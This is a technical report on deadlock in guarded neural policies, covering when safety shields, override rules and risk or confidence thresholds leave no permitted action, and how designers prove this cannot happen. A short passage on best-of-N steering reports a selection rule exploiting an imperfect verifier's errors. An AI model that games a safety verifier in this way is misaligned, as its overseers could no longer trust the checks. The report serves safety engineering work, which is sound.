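# Deadlock in guarded neural policies: when safety rules leave no permitted action, and what the system does next

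## Guards, thresholds and the state with no permitted action

A guarded neural policy is a control system in which a neural network proposes an action and a separate layer, the guard, checks it against safety rules before the system acts. Engineers have used this arrangement in robots, drones, job schedulers and network traffic controllers. Sometimes the rules exclude every action the system could take, a state called deadlock. Depending on its design, the system may then loosen a rule, take the best of the rejected actions, or use a fixed response such as stopping.

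Engineers add guards to neural networks because they cannot tell from a network's weights how it will behave on an input it has never met, even if they have seen it perform well. Katz (2020), in *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling*, gives the example of DeepRM, a scheduler whose network assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs. DeepRM performs very well compared with hand-written schedulers, but its network sometimes selects a slot in the queue that holds no job. Its developers added a rule that whenever the network selects an empty slot, the system passes, which means it starts no new job and waits for running ones to finish. Katz calls this an override rule and writes it as a triple: a condition on the network's inputs, a condition on its outputs, and the action that replaces the network's choice when both conditions hold. Developers may have to keep adding rules,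 because faults may appear only after deployment. Other authors call this kind of guard a shield or a safety filter.

### States, actions and policies

The usual mathematical model of such a system is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the system is in a state, such as a position on a grid, and takes an action, such as a move north. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and that action. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time.

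A neural policy typically computes a score for every action, and the controller executes the action with the highest score. If the scores are probabilities, they sum to 1. A guard that receives all the scores, rather than only the chosen action, can also determine which action ranked second.

### Before the policy or after it

A guard can act before or after the policy chooses an action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes both arrangements. At every step, its preemptive shield removes the available actions that would break the safety specification, and the policy chooses from the rest. Its post-posed shield checks the action the policy has chosen and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe. The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) calls these pre-shielding and post-shielding.

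Pre-shielding leaves the final decision with the policy, but it needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, as versions of several common algorithms do. Post-shielding works with any policy, including one that is already trained, because the network needs no information about the guard. The difficulty during training is that when the guard substitutes an action, the reward results from the substitute and not from the action the policy chose. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing the rejected action or assigning it the substitute's reward. With either method, the trained policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the guard has to stay in place after training.

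A guard placed after the policy also needs a way to pick a substitute action. In Katz's design, the system goes down the list of actions ranked by score until it finds one that no rule blocks. If every action is blocked, the system is deadlocked and execution terminates. If the guard comes before the policy, the same state appears as an empty list of permitted actions.

### The admissible set

Both kinds of guard compute, openly or implicitly, the set of actions that may go ahead in the current state $s$:

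$$\text{Adm}(s) = A(s) \setminus B(s) \setminus F(s)$$

Here $A(s)$ is the set of available actions, those the system could carry out without a guard. $B(s)$ holds the hard blocks, actions that a rule forbids whatever their score. $F(s)$ holds the actions that fail a numerical threshold. A deadlock is a state in which $\text{Adm}(s)$ is empty. Katz's formula has only the first two terms, the events that some component requests minus the events that some component blocks. The third term, $F(s)$, covers guards that also apply a threshold.

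A hard block can depend on the current state, and a well-built one also accounts for what could happen next. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. Once opened, the inflow valve must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear, and up to 2 litres a second may flow in while nothing flows out. Up to 6 litres can therefore enter before the controller can close the valve, so the shield forbids opening it at any level above 93 litres, even though nothing has gone wrong yet at 94.

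The designer also decides which actions $A(s)$ contains. DeepRM's network can select "pass", so doing nothing is one of its available actions. A robot whose network chooses only among directions of travel cannot select standing still, so it stops only when something outside the policy makes it stop.

### Confidence and risk

A threshold can apply to either confidence or risk. Confidence is the probability that the network assigns to an action in the current state, and it measures how strongly the policy favours that action over the others. Risk is the probability that the system will break a safety rule within a stated number of steps if it takes the action and then makes the safest choices available.

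| | Confidence threshold | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Where the number comes from | the network's output | a model of the world |
| An action passes if its value is | at or above the bar | at or below the bar |
| To loosen the guard | lower the bar | raise the bar |

The last row causes trouble in reading the literature, where "lowering the threshold" may mean letting more actions through or fewer.

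The definition of risk follows *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which classes an action as safe if its risk over $h$ steps is at most a number $\varepsilon$. The calculation works backwards from the disasters. Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps that any behaviour can achieve from state $s$. It equals 1 if $s$ is itself unsafe, and with no steps left it equals 0 for every other state. In between,

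$$\text{risk}_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s'), \qquad x_h(s) = \min_a \text{risk}_h(s,a).$$

In the survey's example, a delivery drone flies across a grid of cells in a southwest wind. From one cell next to a building, the modelled moves are North and East. East ends in the building whatever the wind does, so its risk is 1. North succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise hits the building, so its risk is at least $1-p$. If the wind displaces the drone 5 per cent of the time, a guard with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ rejects East and permits North, provided the next cell is nearly safe. A guard with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ rejects both. The survey calls the set of states with at least one safe action the winning region. For a guard that uses only a risk threshold, the deadlocks are exactly the states outside the winning region.

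The horizon $h$ has to be finite in most probabilistic settings, because even a very unlikely accident becomes certain if the system runs forever and the risk never goes away. Engineers may set $h$ to the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

Risk in this sense is measured for one action at a time, so a threshold on it does not bound the risk of a whole run. The survey gives a four-step example. At each step the system can take a harmless action or one that leads to disaster with probability 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the guard permits the dangerous action every time, because each action's risk is calculated as if only harmless actions will follow. A policy that takes the dangerous action at all four steps leads to disaster with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 0.34.

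A network can have low confidence in a safe action and high confidence in a dangerous one. In the middle of an empty hall, it may split its probability evenly among three directions. Each then has a confidence of one third and falls below a threshold of 0.4, though none of them is dangerous. A network may also assign 0.95 to driving through a glass door that its training never included. Katz points out that slight changes to an image could fool recognition networks that had seemed to perform spectacularly, so a high score is weak evidence about harm on unfamiliar inputs. Risk figures can also mislead, because they depend on a model. If the model marks a dangerous state as harmless, the guard gives no protection against reaching that state.

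### Safety, liveness, deadlock and standstill

The terms for judging what a guard achieves come from the study of ordinary programs. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) separated two kinds of property of programs that run several processes at once, because each kind needs different methods of proof. A safety property states that something will not happen. Lamport's example is that a program given correct input never stops with a wrong answer. A liveness property states that something must happen, for instance that the program eventually stops.

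Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalized the distinction in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, in which a run that ends repeats its last state forever, and a property $P$ as a set of such sequences. $P$ is a safety property if every execution $\sigma$ outside $P$ has a finite beginning $\sigma_i$ such that $\sigma_i\beta$ is outside $P$ for every continuation $\beta$. $P$ is a liveness property if every finite sequence $\alpha$ has some continuation $\beta$ that puts $\alpha\beta$ in $P$. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "deliver the parcel without hitting anything" combines "never hit anything" with "eventually deliver".

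Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. "The drone eventually arrives" is a liveness requirement because the drone could always still arrive later. If the requirement is instead "The drone arrives within 30 minutes", it is a safety requirement, because a drone that hasn't arrived by then has permanently violated it.

Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock among their examples of safety properties. The bad thing is entering the deadlocked state, and an observer can identify the moment it occurs. Their corresponding liveness example is freedom from starvation, which requires that a process make progress infinitely often.

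Whether any action is admissible also separates deadlock from standstill. A deadlocked system has no admissible action, while a system at a standstill has at least one and may even be busy, but gets no nearer to its goal. DeepRM would be at a standstill if it passed forever with jobs in the queue. Katz discusses a possible standstill in Custard, a neural controller that sets the rate at which a computer sends data. The network might settle on a rate below the available bandwidth and never try a higher one. Engineers can detect a deadlock by inspecting the current state. No finite record can prove that a standstill will last, so in practice they use a rule of thumb, such as Katz's test for Custard of "ten rounds with identical inputs and outputs".

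A deadlock usually damages liveness as well. A ground robot that halts when its admissible set is empty may satisfy "never drive into anything" indefinitely, but it will not reach its destination. A drone in the air or a car on a motorway may not even stay safe, because its surroundings keep changing while it has no permitted action.

Robotics papers often use "deadlock" for what this report calls a standstill. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions about congestion, sensing and braking, that moving agents always keep a safe distance from one another and that every conflict between them clears in finite time. "Deadlock-free" in the title refers to the second result, which guarantees progress but does not address whether a rule has left an agent with no permitted action.

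Control theory has its own terms for systems whose actions are continuous quantities such as steering angle or thrust. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) applies Lamport's terms to these systems. Safety means that the system never leaves a given set of states, and settling at a target point is an example of liveness. For each state, the paper defines the set of inputs that keep the system safe, which is the continuous counterpart of the admissible set. Confusingly, it uses "admissible inputs" for everything the motors can physically do before any safety condition applies, which corresponds to the available actions.

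### A robot with three moves

A small wheeled robot can go Forward, Left or Right. Suppose that in its current state the network assigns these moves probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The guard passes only actions with a confidence of at least 0.4. An obstacle stands on the robot's left, so a hard block forbids Left.

Either rule alone would leave the robot something to do. Without the obstacle, Left would clear the bar. Without the bar, Forward and Right would both remain, and neither of them need be dangerous, since the guard rejects them only because the network gives them low probabilities. With both rules in force the subtraction runs

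$$\{\text{Forward}, \text{Left}, \text{Right}\} \setminus \{\text{Left}\} \setminus \{\text{Forward}, \text{Right}\} = \varnothing$$

and the robot has no permitted action.

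## How rules and thresholds come to exclude every action

Two hard blocks can together exclude every action, as the hard block and the confidence threshold did for the robot with three moves. A threshold can also exclude every action on its own when the network's confidence is spread across several actions, when every action is dangerous, or when the guard has poor information about the danger.

### Rules that conflict

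Katz builds guards with scenario-based modeling, in which each behaviour of a system is a separate program called a scenario. Scenarios do not communicate with one another. Each runs until it reaches a synchronization point, where it declares which events it requests, blocks, or only waits for. A central mechanism then triggers one event that at least one scenario requests and none blocks, and the scenarios that requested or waited for that event continue. In a toy model of a water tank, one scenario requests hot water three times and another requests cold water three times. A third keeps the temperature stable by blocking events so that hot and cold alternate, and the programmer can add it without changing the other two.

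The neural network is modeled as one more scenario. This scenario waits for an input and then requests every possible output, and the mechanism runs the actual network to decide which output to trigger. By convention, override rules may block outputs but may not request them, so a rule can force a particular action only by blocking all the others.

When scenarios run together, the mechanism takes the union of their blocks. With $k$ rules, the actions left over are

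$$A(s) \setminus \big(B_1(s) \cup B_2(s) \cup \dots \cup B_k(s)\big).$$

Any rule can block an action and no rule can override another, so adding a rule can remove actions from the permitted set but never restore one. A guard that has run for years without deadlock can deadlock after an engineer adds another rule.

Katz gives an example with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two actions, $y_1$ and $y_2$. A correction rule forces the system to perform $y_2$ by blocking $y_1$ whenever $x_1$ is positive and $x_2$ is smaller than $x_1$. Another modeler, worried that the network might always advise $y_2$, adds a variety rule that blocks $y_2$ once after three $y_2$ outputs in a row. Suppose the input $(2, 1)$, which meets the correction rule's condition, arrives repeatedly. The system performs $y_2$ three times, and then the variety rule blocks $y_2$ while the correction rule still blocks $y_1$,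 so no action remains. Katz describes three such inputs in a row as enough. Strictly speaking, the deadlock occurs in the next round, and only if that round's input also meets the correction rule's condition, because the variety rule acts only after three $y_2$ outputs.

Each rule on its own always permits one action. The correction rule also produces the run of $y_2$ outputs that activates the variety rule, so the conflict would arise even if the network's own output were always $y_1$. Testing the rules separately would not reveal this conflict, so Katz recommends an automatic check for deadlock after each new rule is added.

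The job scheduler DeepRM could deadlock in the same way. Katz notes that its rule against selecting empty queue slots can't cause a deadlock alone, because it never blocks "pass". Suppose an engineer also gave DeepRM the rule that Katz wrote for the network controller Custard, which blocks the previous output after ten rounds with identical inputs and outputs. If the queue stays empty and nothing else changes, the scheduler passes ten times in a row. In the next round, one rule blocks all five slots and the other blocks "pass", leaving no permitted action.

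Rules can also conflict by requesting different things, with milder results. Ashrov and Katz (2023), in *Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override Rules*, added two rules to Aurora, another neural controller that sets a computer's sending rate. One rule lowers the rate when other traffic needs the bandwidth, and the other raises it again afterwards. Both could have requested a rate at once, so they gave the second rule priority. Priority can settle such a conflict because either request provides a rate to use, whereas two rules that block actions may together leave no action to choose.

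When an action is a number, constraints conflict if no number satisfies them all. In Katz's example, one scenario requests an integer of at least 5 and another blocks everything from 7 upwards, so a constraint solver can choose 6. If a further rule blocked every value below 7, the solver would find no solution. A motor's physical limits remove values in the same way.

### Confidence thresholds

Ashrov and Katz tested a confidence threshold on a simulated Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target in a maze without a map. Its network receives distance readings from a laser scanner, along with the angle and distance to the target, and returns a probability for each of three moves: forward, left and right. The paper gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 as an example output. The controller picks a move at random according to the network's probabilities, so it sometimes carries out a move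 with a low probability.

The robot had two override rules. The obstacle rule blocked the forward move when the forward-facing distance readings fell below 0.22, to prevent a collision. The conservative-action rule was the confidence threshold, which Ashrov and Katz introduced after noticing that weaker agents, such as those that reached the target about half the time, repeatedly sampled low-probability moves and often crashed.

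To measure the effect of the conservative-action rule, Ashrov and Katz trained agents whose success rates ranged from 4 to 96 per cent. Each agent attempted the maze from 100 random starting points without the rule and then again with it. The rule reduced collisions considerably, though less for the stronger agents, perhaps because they were confident more often and so activated it less. Success rates generally rose, and Ashrov and Katz suggest that agents with success rates between 16 and 70 per cent had learned to navigate but needed help with obstacles. Successful runs also took fewer steps on average.

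These results show that a threshold can help a controller that acts at random, but not how much of the benefit comes from the threshold itself. A threshold above one half allows at most one move, so instead of choosing at random, the controller has either the network's top choice or no permitted move. Agents that always took their top choice might have improved as much, but the experiment did not test this. The average number of steps covers only successful runs, which were not the same runs with and without the rule. Ashrov and Katz present the results in charts but do not state the threshold or how often no move met it.

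Whether a threshold can empty the set depends on the number of actions. If a network assigns probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ to $n$ actions, these sum to 1, so the largest is at least their average:

$$\max_i p_i \ge \frac{1}{n}.$$

With $n$ actions, a threshold $\tau$ of at most $1/n$ always lets at least one through. Any higher threshold can exclude them all, because the network may give each action a probability of exactly $1/n$. The limit is one third for the Turtlebot's three moves, and adding an action lowers it. A threshold of 0.3 always permits at least one of three moves, but if the designer adds a fourth, the network may assign 0.25 to each and all four fail.

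This guarantee holds only when the threshold is the sole rule. If hard blocks remove actions with a total probability of $b$ and leave $m$ actions, the largest remaining probability is only guaranteed to be at least $(1-b)/m$. For example, if the network gives Left 0.98 and the other two moves 0.01 each, and an obstacle blocks Left, even a threshold of 0.02 excludes every move. Engineers write override rules to catch a network's confident mistakes, so $b$ is likely to be large when such a rule fires.

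A designer can restore a bound of $1/m$ by dividing the remaining probabilities by $1-b$, so that they sum to 1 again. For the three-move robot, this raises Forward from 0.2 to 0.4 and Right from 0.3 to 0.6, so both meet the threshold of 0.4. The new values show only the relative probabilities of the two moves, not whether the network originally gave either one a high probability. Neither bound applies if a network scores each action separately and the scores need not sum to a fixed total.

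The first version of the conservative-action rule could not detect when no move was acceptable. It kept replaying the input, running the network and drawing another move until one met the threshold. The same network returns the same probabilities for the same input, so only the random draw changes. If some unblocked move meets the threshold, each draw succeeds with probability at least $\tau$, and the loop needs at most $1/\tau$ draws on average, or 2.5 for a threshold of 0.4. If none does, the loop never ends and the robot receives no new command. Ashrov and Katz do not discuss this case for the first version, but it follows from the design. A limit on the number of draws would make this case detectable, because if an acceptable move exists and the threshold is 0.4, the probability of twenty failures in a row is at most $0.6^{20}$, about 0.00004. Their revised version examines all the outputs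 together, so it can detect that none passes, and they suggest that it could then lower the threshold.

### Risk thresholds

A guard with a risk threshold can permit every action in a sequence that ends in deadlock. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this problem for a memoryless guard, which uses only the current state. Such a guard does not account for risk the system has already run, and the system can reach a state in which no action meets the threshold.

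This can happen because the risk of an action is an average over the states that might come next, weighted by their probabilities, and an average below the limit can include states far above it. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and a drone can fly through a gap between two buildings. It has a 0.8 probability of coming out safely into open air and a 0.2 probability of being pushed by a gust into a courtyard, from which even the best way out has a collision risk of 0.4. The risk of entering the gap is $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$, so the guard permits it. If the drone ends up in the courtyard, every action has a risk of at least 0.4 and the guard rejects them all. If the drone's route passes through five such gaps, the chance that it lands in a courtyard along the way is $1 - 0.8^5$, about two in three.

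The limit restricts how often the worst traps occur. With a limit of $\varepsilon$, a permitted action has a probability of at most $\varepsilon / c$ of leading to a state whose lowest achievable risk is $c$ or more. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $c = 0.4$, that is at most one time in four. When $c$ is only slightly above $\varepsilon$, the bound is close to 1 and gives almost no protection.

A risk limit of zero prevents permitted actions from leading to deadlock, provided the guard's model is correct and its horizon unlimited. An action's risk is the average of the risks of the states that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. Since risks cannot be negative, the average is zero only if each of them is zero, so every state that might follow a permitted action also has a permitted action. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) start from guards of this kind, called classical shields, in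 *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. They note that such a shield may block most actions, since it forbids any that could lead to disaster with even a tiny probability. For a drone in gusty wind, where every manoeuvre carries some risk, the shield would permit no action from the start.

### Guards that remember past risk

A guard could instead track the risk already taken. Heck and colleagues use a small example to show why a limit on total risk requires this. A system twice chooses whether to take a risky action, which carries a 0.1 chance of disaster, and then faces an unavoidable 0.1 chance of disaster at a last stage. The limit for the whole run is 0.2. Taking the risky action once gives a total risk of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, but taking it twice gives $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$, which exceeds the limit. The risky action is therefore acceptable at the second choice only if the system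 did not take it at the first, and a memoryless guard has no record of that.

The form of the account determines whether a guard with memory can deadlock. If it compares an action's full risk with what remains of a budget, the drone in the courtyard still has no permitted action, because even its best way out costs 0.4. Heck and colleagues define a quantity that charges only for avoidable risk. Their incurred risk is

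$$\sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k, d_{k+1}) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big),$$

where $V_{\min}(s_k)$ is the lowest risk that any behaviour can achieve from the state at step $k$, $Q_{\min}(s_k, d_{k+1})$ is the risk if the system makes choice $d_{k+1}$ there and acts as safely as possible afterwards, and $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of having reached that point. Their "optimistic" shield permits a choice while the sum stays within the total limit minus the unavoidable risk at the start. In the example this allowance is $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. The first risky action uses up $0.19 - 0.10 = 0.09$. The second would add $0.9 \times 0.09 = 0.081$ and exceed the allowance, so the shield restricts the system to the safest action. The safest action always costs nothing on this account, so the set is never empty.

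In return, the optimistic shield gives a weaker guarantee. It never interferes with a policy that respects the limit, but it may let through one that does not. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems for which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. In their proof, a system enters one of two rooms at random, and each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one. The limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room respects the limit, while a policy that takes it in both always ends in disaster. If the policy selects the fatal action in the first room, the right response depends on what it would have done in the second, which the shield never observes.

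A guard that guarantees that every policy stays within the limit must reject some actions that belong to acceptable policies. The "pessimistic" shield of Heck and colleagues provides this guarantee by assuming the worst about everything it has not observed. In their experiments, it permitted only the actions that a classical shield would permit.

### Short horizons

A guard that checks only a few steps ahead can cause a deadlock even without randomness. When it approves an action, it has checked the next $h$ steps. One step later it checks $h$ steps again, and the last of these is new. A danger found in that new step may already be unavoidable, in which case the guard rejects every action.

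Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank whose valve admits up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for three seconds once opened. Suppose a guard checks only one second ahead. At 97 litres, the guard permits opening the valve because the level can rise to at most 99. A second later, the only available action is to keep the valve open, which the guard rejects because the level could reach 101. A guard that checked three seconds ahead would not have allowed the valve to be opened.

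Brorholt and colleagues varied the horizon in simulated environments, with a risk limit of 0.05. They recorded how often the trained policy ended an episode unsafely, which measures the harm from a short horizon but does not count deadlocks. In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, and must then follow it for 100 steps. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the agent took the dangerous road, and 40.1 per cent of episodes were unsafe. With horizons of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and no episode was unsafe. An agent already on the dangerous road cannot leave it, so once enough of the danger comes within the horizon, every continuation exceeds the guard's risk limit.

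A longer horizon also excludes more actions in any given state, because the probability of an accident within 200 steps is never lower than the probability of one within 100. In the gravity environment, an agent must collect rewards near a gravity well without falling in. Lengthening the horizon from 6 steps to 200 reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, but the average reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24. Designers who extend the horizon to remove late deadlocks must therefore accept a guard that forbids much of the useful behaviour from the start.

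### Errors of model and perception

An imprecise model can make every action look dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues studied a guard that learns its model while the agent is training. The guard's designers know which states can follow each action but not how probable each one is, so the guard uses the agent's experience to estimate a lower and an upper bound for each probability. In their example, the risk of an action is between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent. A robust guard uses the higher figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic guard uses the lower figure and permits it.

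With little experience, the bounds are wide and the robust guard rejects every action. In the experiments, the guard switched to a substitute rule whenever no action met the limit of 0.05, and Brorholt and colleagues recorded how often it switched. Before the model's first update, which came after 1,000 training episodes, the robust guards relied mainly on the substitute rule. After one or two updates, some action usually met the limit in four of the five environments. The exception was a task in which an aircraft has to avoid another that changes altitude at random, because learning the other aircraft's behaviour takes more data. A version of the guard whose bounds carried a statistical guarantee also needed more data than the others, and its bounds sometimes never became precise enough.

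These deadlocks tend to sustain themselves. A blocked action produces no data, so the estimate of its risk stays imprecise and the guard keeps blocking it. Brorholt and colleagues addressed this by letting the agent ignore the guard whenever it explored at random, which happened on 5 per cent of steps. When they restricted exploration to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions once the guard had found one acceptable route, and it missed better routes in two environments.

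A perfect model is of limited use if the system cannot tell which state it is in. Cameras and other sensors leave several states possible, and a careful guard has to allow for all of them. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) starts from a guard that would work if the state were known and extends it to a range of beliefs, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible states. The extended guard permits an action only if it is acceptable with at least a set probability under every belief in the range.

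Uncertainty can produce a deadlock even when every possible state has a safe action. Suppose a robot in fog is equally likely to be beside the left or right wall of a corridor, and a barrier blocks the way ahead. It could safely turn right if it is beside the left wall, or left if it is beside the right wall. If the guard permits only actions with at least a 0.9 probability of being safe, it blocks both turns, because each has only a 0.5 probability.

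*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) tested a guard for a taxiing aircraft that relies on an imperfect vision system. The guard could improve safety, but it also left the aircraft stuck in states where no action was permitted. The paper adds that stuck states are in general unavoidable under shielding, even with perfect perception. This is true of guards that tolerate some risk or look only a limited number of steps ahead, as the drone and the water tank illustrate. The claim is too strong for a classical shield that starts in a safe state with a correct model, since every action it permits leads only to states with another permitted action.

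### Too few candidates

Some robots have too many possible movements for any guard to check them all, so the policy proposes a handful of candidates and the guard checks only those. If they all fail, the system has no permitted action, even though there may be an acceptable movement that the policy did not propose.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, recorded how often this happens. They used a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on simulated tasks such as placing an apple on a plate without touching a nearby hand. At each decision the model proposed up to 75 short movement sequences. A verifier predicted the result of each over five control steps, and the robot carried out the chosen sequence before planning again. To imitate an imperfect verifier,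 the researchers added random errors to the predicted object positions, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each coordinate.

They then applied a selection rule to saved decisions from 400 episodes, using the first 5, 10, 30, 50 or all 75 candidates. The rule discards every candidate with a predicted safety violation and takes the most useful of the rest. The paper does not state how many decisions these episodes contained, but its other figures limit the number. An episode lasts at most 200 control steps with a new decision every five, so 400 episodes contain at most 16,000 decisions. The paper lists 20,035 decisions under the same kind of error for a larger set of tasks that includes these. If that set consisted of 600 episodes, ten for each task, the other 200 contained at most 8,000 decisions, which leaves at least 12,035 for the 400.

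| Candidates | Decisions with no candidate predicted safe | Estimated share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 268 | 1.7–2.2% |
| 10 | 68 | 0.4–0.6% |
| 30 | 3 | about 0.02% |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 0 | 0 |

Adding candidates reduces this kind of deadlock, but the first few additions help less than they would if every candidate had the same independent chance of failing at every decision. In that case, doubling the number of candidates from 5 to 10 would square the share of empty decisions and leave only four to six of them. The actual number was 68, so the failures must cluster in difficult situations where most of the model's proposals look unsafe.

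Some of the 268 cases with an empty set may have been false alarms, because errors in the predicted positions can make a harmless movement look like a violation. Khattar and colleagues did not test whether stopping would have been safe in these cases. The saved decisions came from episodes in which a different selection rule controlled the robot, so a robot that followed the safety-first rule throughout might meet deadlocks more or less often.

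Extra candidates can also lead to more unsafe selections when the verifier makes mistakes. The rule selected an action that looked safe but broke a safety constraint at 95 decisions with 5 candidates and at 161 with 75. Khattar and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger search, which finds more actions that score well only because the verifier is wrong about them. Part of the rise may simply come from the 268 decisions at which the rule selected nothing with 5 candidates, which the count leaves out. With 75 candidates, the rule selected an action at all of them, and some of those actions may have been unsafe.

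## Proving in advance that an action will always remain

A designer can often rule out deadlock before the system runs. The simplest way is to choose one action that no rule may block, so that it remains available however many rules engineers add. In the job scheduler DeepRM, that action is "pass", which Katz's rule against selecting empty queue slots does not block.

This convention is easy to enforce because an engineer can check each rule separately. It must also cover thresholds: if the guard requires a confidence of 0.4, "pass" needs an exemption, since the network may give it a probability of only 0.1. The convention also weakens some useful rules. For example, a rule that blocks any output repeated for ten rounds would have to exempt "pass", and the scheduler could then pass forever while jobs wait, without ever being deadlocked.

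The protected action must also be safe in every state. Passing is harmless in a scheduler, but a car on a motorway may have no single action that is always safe. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about robots in complex and changing surroundings. Without such an action, the designer has to prove that every reachable state has some permitted action, which may differ from state to state.

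### Checking the rules after each change

The automatic check that Katz recommends after each new rule uses a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach and looks for violations of a stated property. Each state records each rule's progress, such as how many times in a row the system has performed the same action. The model checker searches for a reachable state in which the rules block every action. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, which is the sequence of inputs and actions that leads to that state. The modeler uses the counterexample to change the conflicting rules, then reruns the check because the change can introduce a new conflict.

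For Katz's conflicting correction and variety rules, the counterexample would be a sequence in which the input $(2,1)$ repeats. One possible repair lets the variety rule block $y_2$ only when the correction rule's condition is false. The guard then never blocks both actions, because it blocks $y_1$ only when that condition is true. The second modeler loses some of the intended variety, since a system that keeps receiving $(2,1)$ will now perform $y_2$ forever.

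The model checker ignores the network's weights and assumes that the network could produce any possible output, so its result holds for any network, including a retrained one. But this assumption also produces false alarms, because a counterexample may depend on outputs that the actual network never gives. The check covers only hard blocks, because a confidence threshold depends on the network's probabilities, which the model leaves out.

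The size of the model can also become a problem, since ten rules with four states each have up to $4^{10}$ combinations of states, about a million. Katz implemented rules for DeepRM and the network controller Custard, but does not report running the deadlock check on either in the evaluation.

### The winning region

A designer can calculate which states are safe to enter and build the guard from the result, instead of searching a finished guard for deadlocks. Alshiekh and colleagues do this by treating safety as a game between the system and its environment. In each round, the environment chooses any next observation the model allows, and then the system chooses an action. The system wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The winning region $W$ is the set of states from which the system can guarantee a win, whatever the environment does.

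The standard calculation works backwards. It starts with $W_0$, the set of all states that are not themselves unsafe, and repeatedly removes the states from which the system could be forced out:

$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{for every observation, some action leads to a state in } W_i \,\}.$$

If there are finitely many states, the removals must end, and the remaining states form $W$. The guard then permits an action exactly when it leads to a state in $W$.

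Consider a system with three states. From A it can move to B or C. Every action in B ends in a crash, and C leads back to A. A guard that checks only one step ahead permits the move from A to B, because B is not a crash. Once the system is in B, the same guard rejects every action. The backward calculation finds the trap in one pass:

| Pass | States kept | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C | none of them is a crash |
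| 1 | A, C | every action in B ends in a crash |
| 2 | A, C | A can move to C, and C can move to A |

The second pass removes nothing, so $W$ is {A, C}. The guard forbids the move from A to B, and the system can go back and forth between A and C forever. If C led to B instead of A, the second pass would remove C and the third would remove A. The winning region would then be empty, so no guard could keep the system safe, whatever state it started in.

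Alshiekh and colleagues use the definition of $W$ to argue that their guard "cannot deadlock". If the system is in $W$, then for every observation that may come next, at least one action leads to a state in $W$. The guard permits that action and blocks every action that leads out of $W$, so the system stays in $W$ and the argument applies again at the next step.

In their water tank example, the calculation checks whether the safety rules can all be met together. The tank must also never run dry, and the three-second minimum applies to closing the valve as well as to opening it. The game has 602 states, most of them winning. Besides refusing to open the valve above 93 litres, the guard keeps it open at low levels until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because up to 3 litres can flow out before the valve may open again. These restrictions never conflict in a 100-litre tank, but they would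 leave no safe way to operate a 6-litre one. Opening the valve could add 6 litres and overflow the tank at any level, while keeping it closed could let the tank run dry. The winning region would be empty, and the designer would learn this before building anything.

### Continuous states and actions

A program cannot go through the states one by one when positions and steering angles are real numbers. Kim and colleagues instead ask whether the safety rules are realizable, which means that for every situation the environment can present, some action satisfies them all. Realizability is stronger than satisfiability, which requires only one situation with an acceptable action. If $\varphi(o,h,a)$ states that action $a$ obeys the rules given observation $o$ and the guard's memory $h$, the two conditions are

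$$\text{satisfiable: } \exists o\,\exists h\,\exists a\; \varphi(o,h,a), \qquad \text{realizable: } \forall o\,\forall h\,\exists a\; \varphi(o,h,a).$$

Suppose a robot must stay inside a corridor 0.8 metres long and can only move exactly 0.5 metres at a time, forwards or backwards. The rule is satisfiable because a robot at one end can step towards the other, but it is not realizable because a robot in the middle would leave the corridor with either step.

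Kim and colleagues call a guard that meets the stronger condition a proper shield. They check realizability before deployment, and during operation the guard can replace a rejected action with the closest permitted one. If the rules can refer back to earlier values without limit, no procedure is certain to finish the check. Kim and colleagues therefore restrict the rules to cases where the current state and action fully determine the safety-relevant parts of the next state, and where the guard keeps a fixed number of steps in memory.

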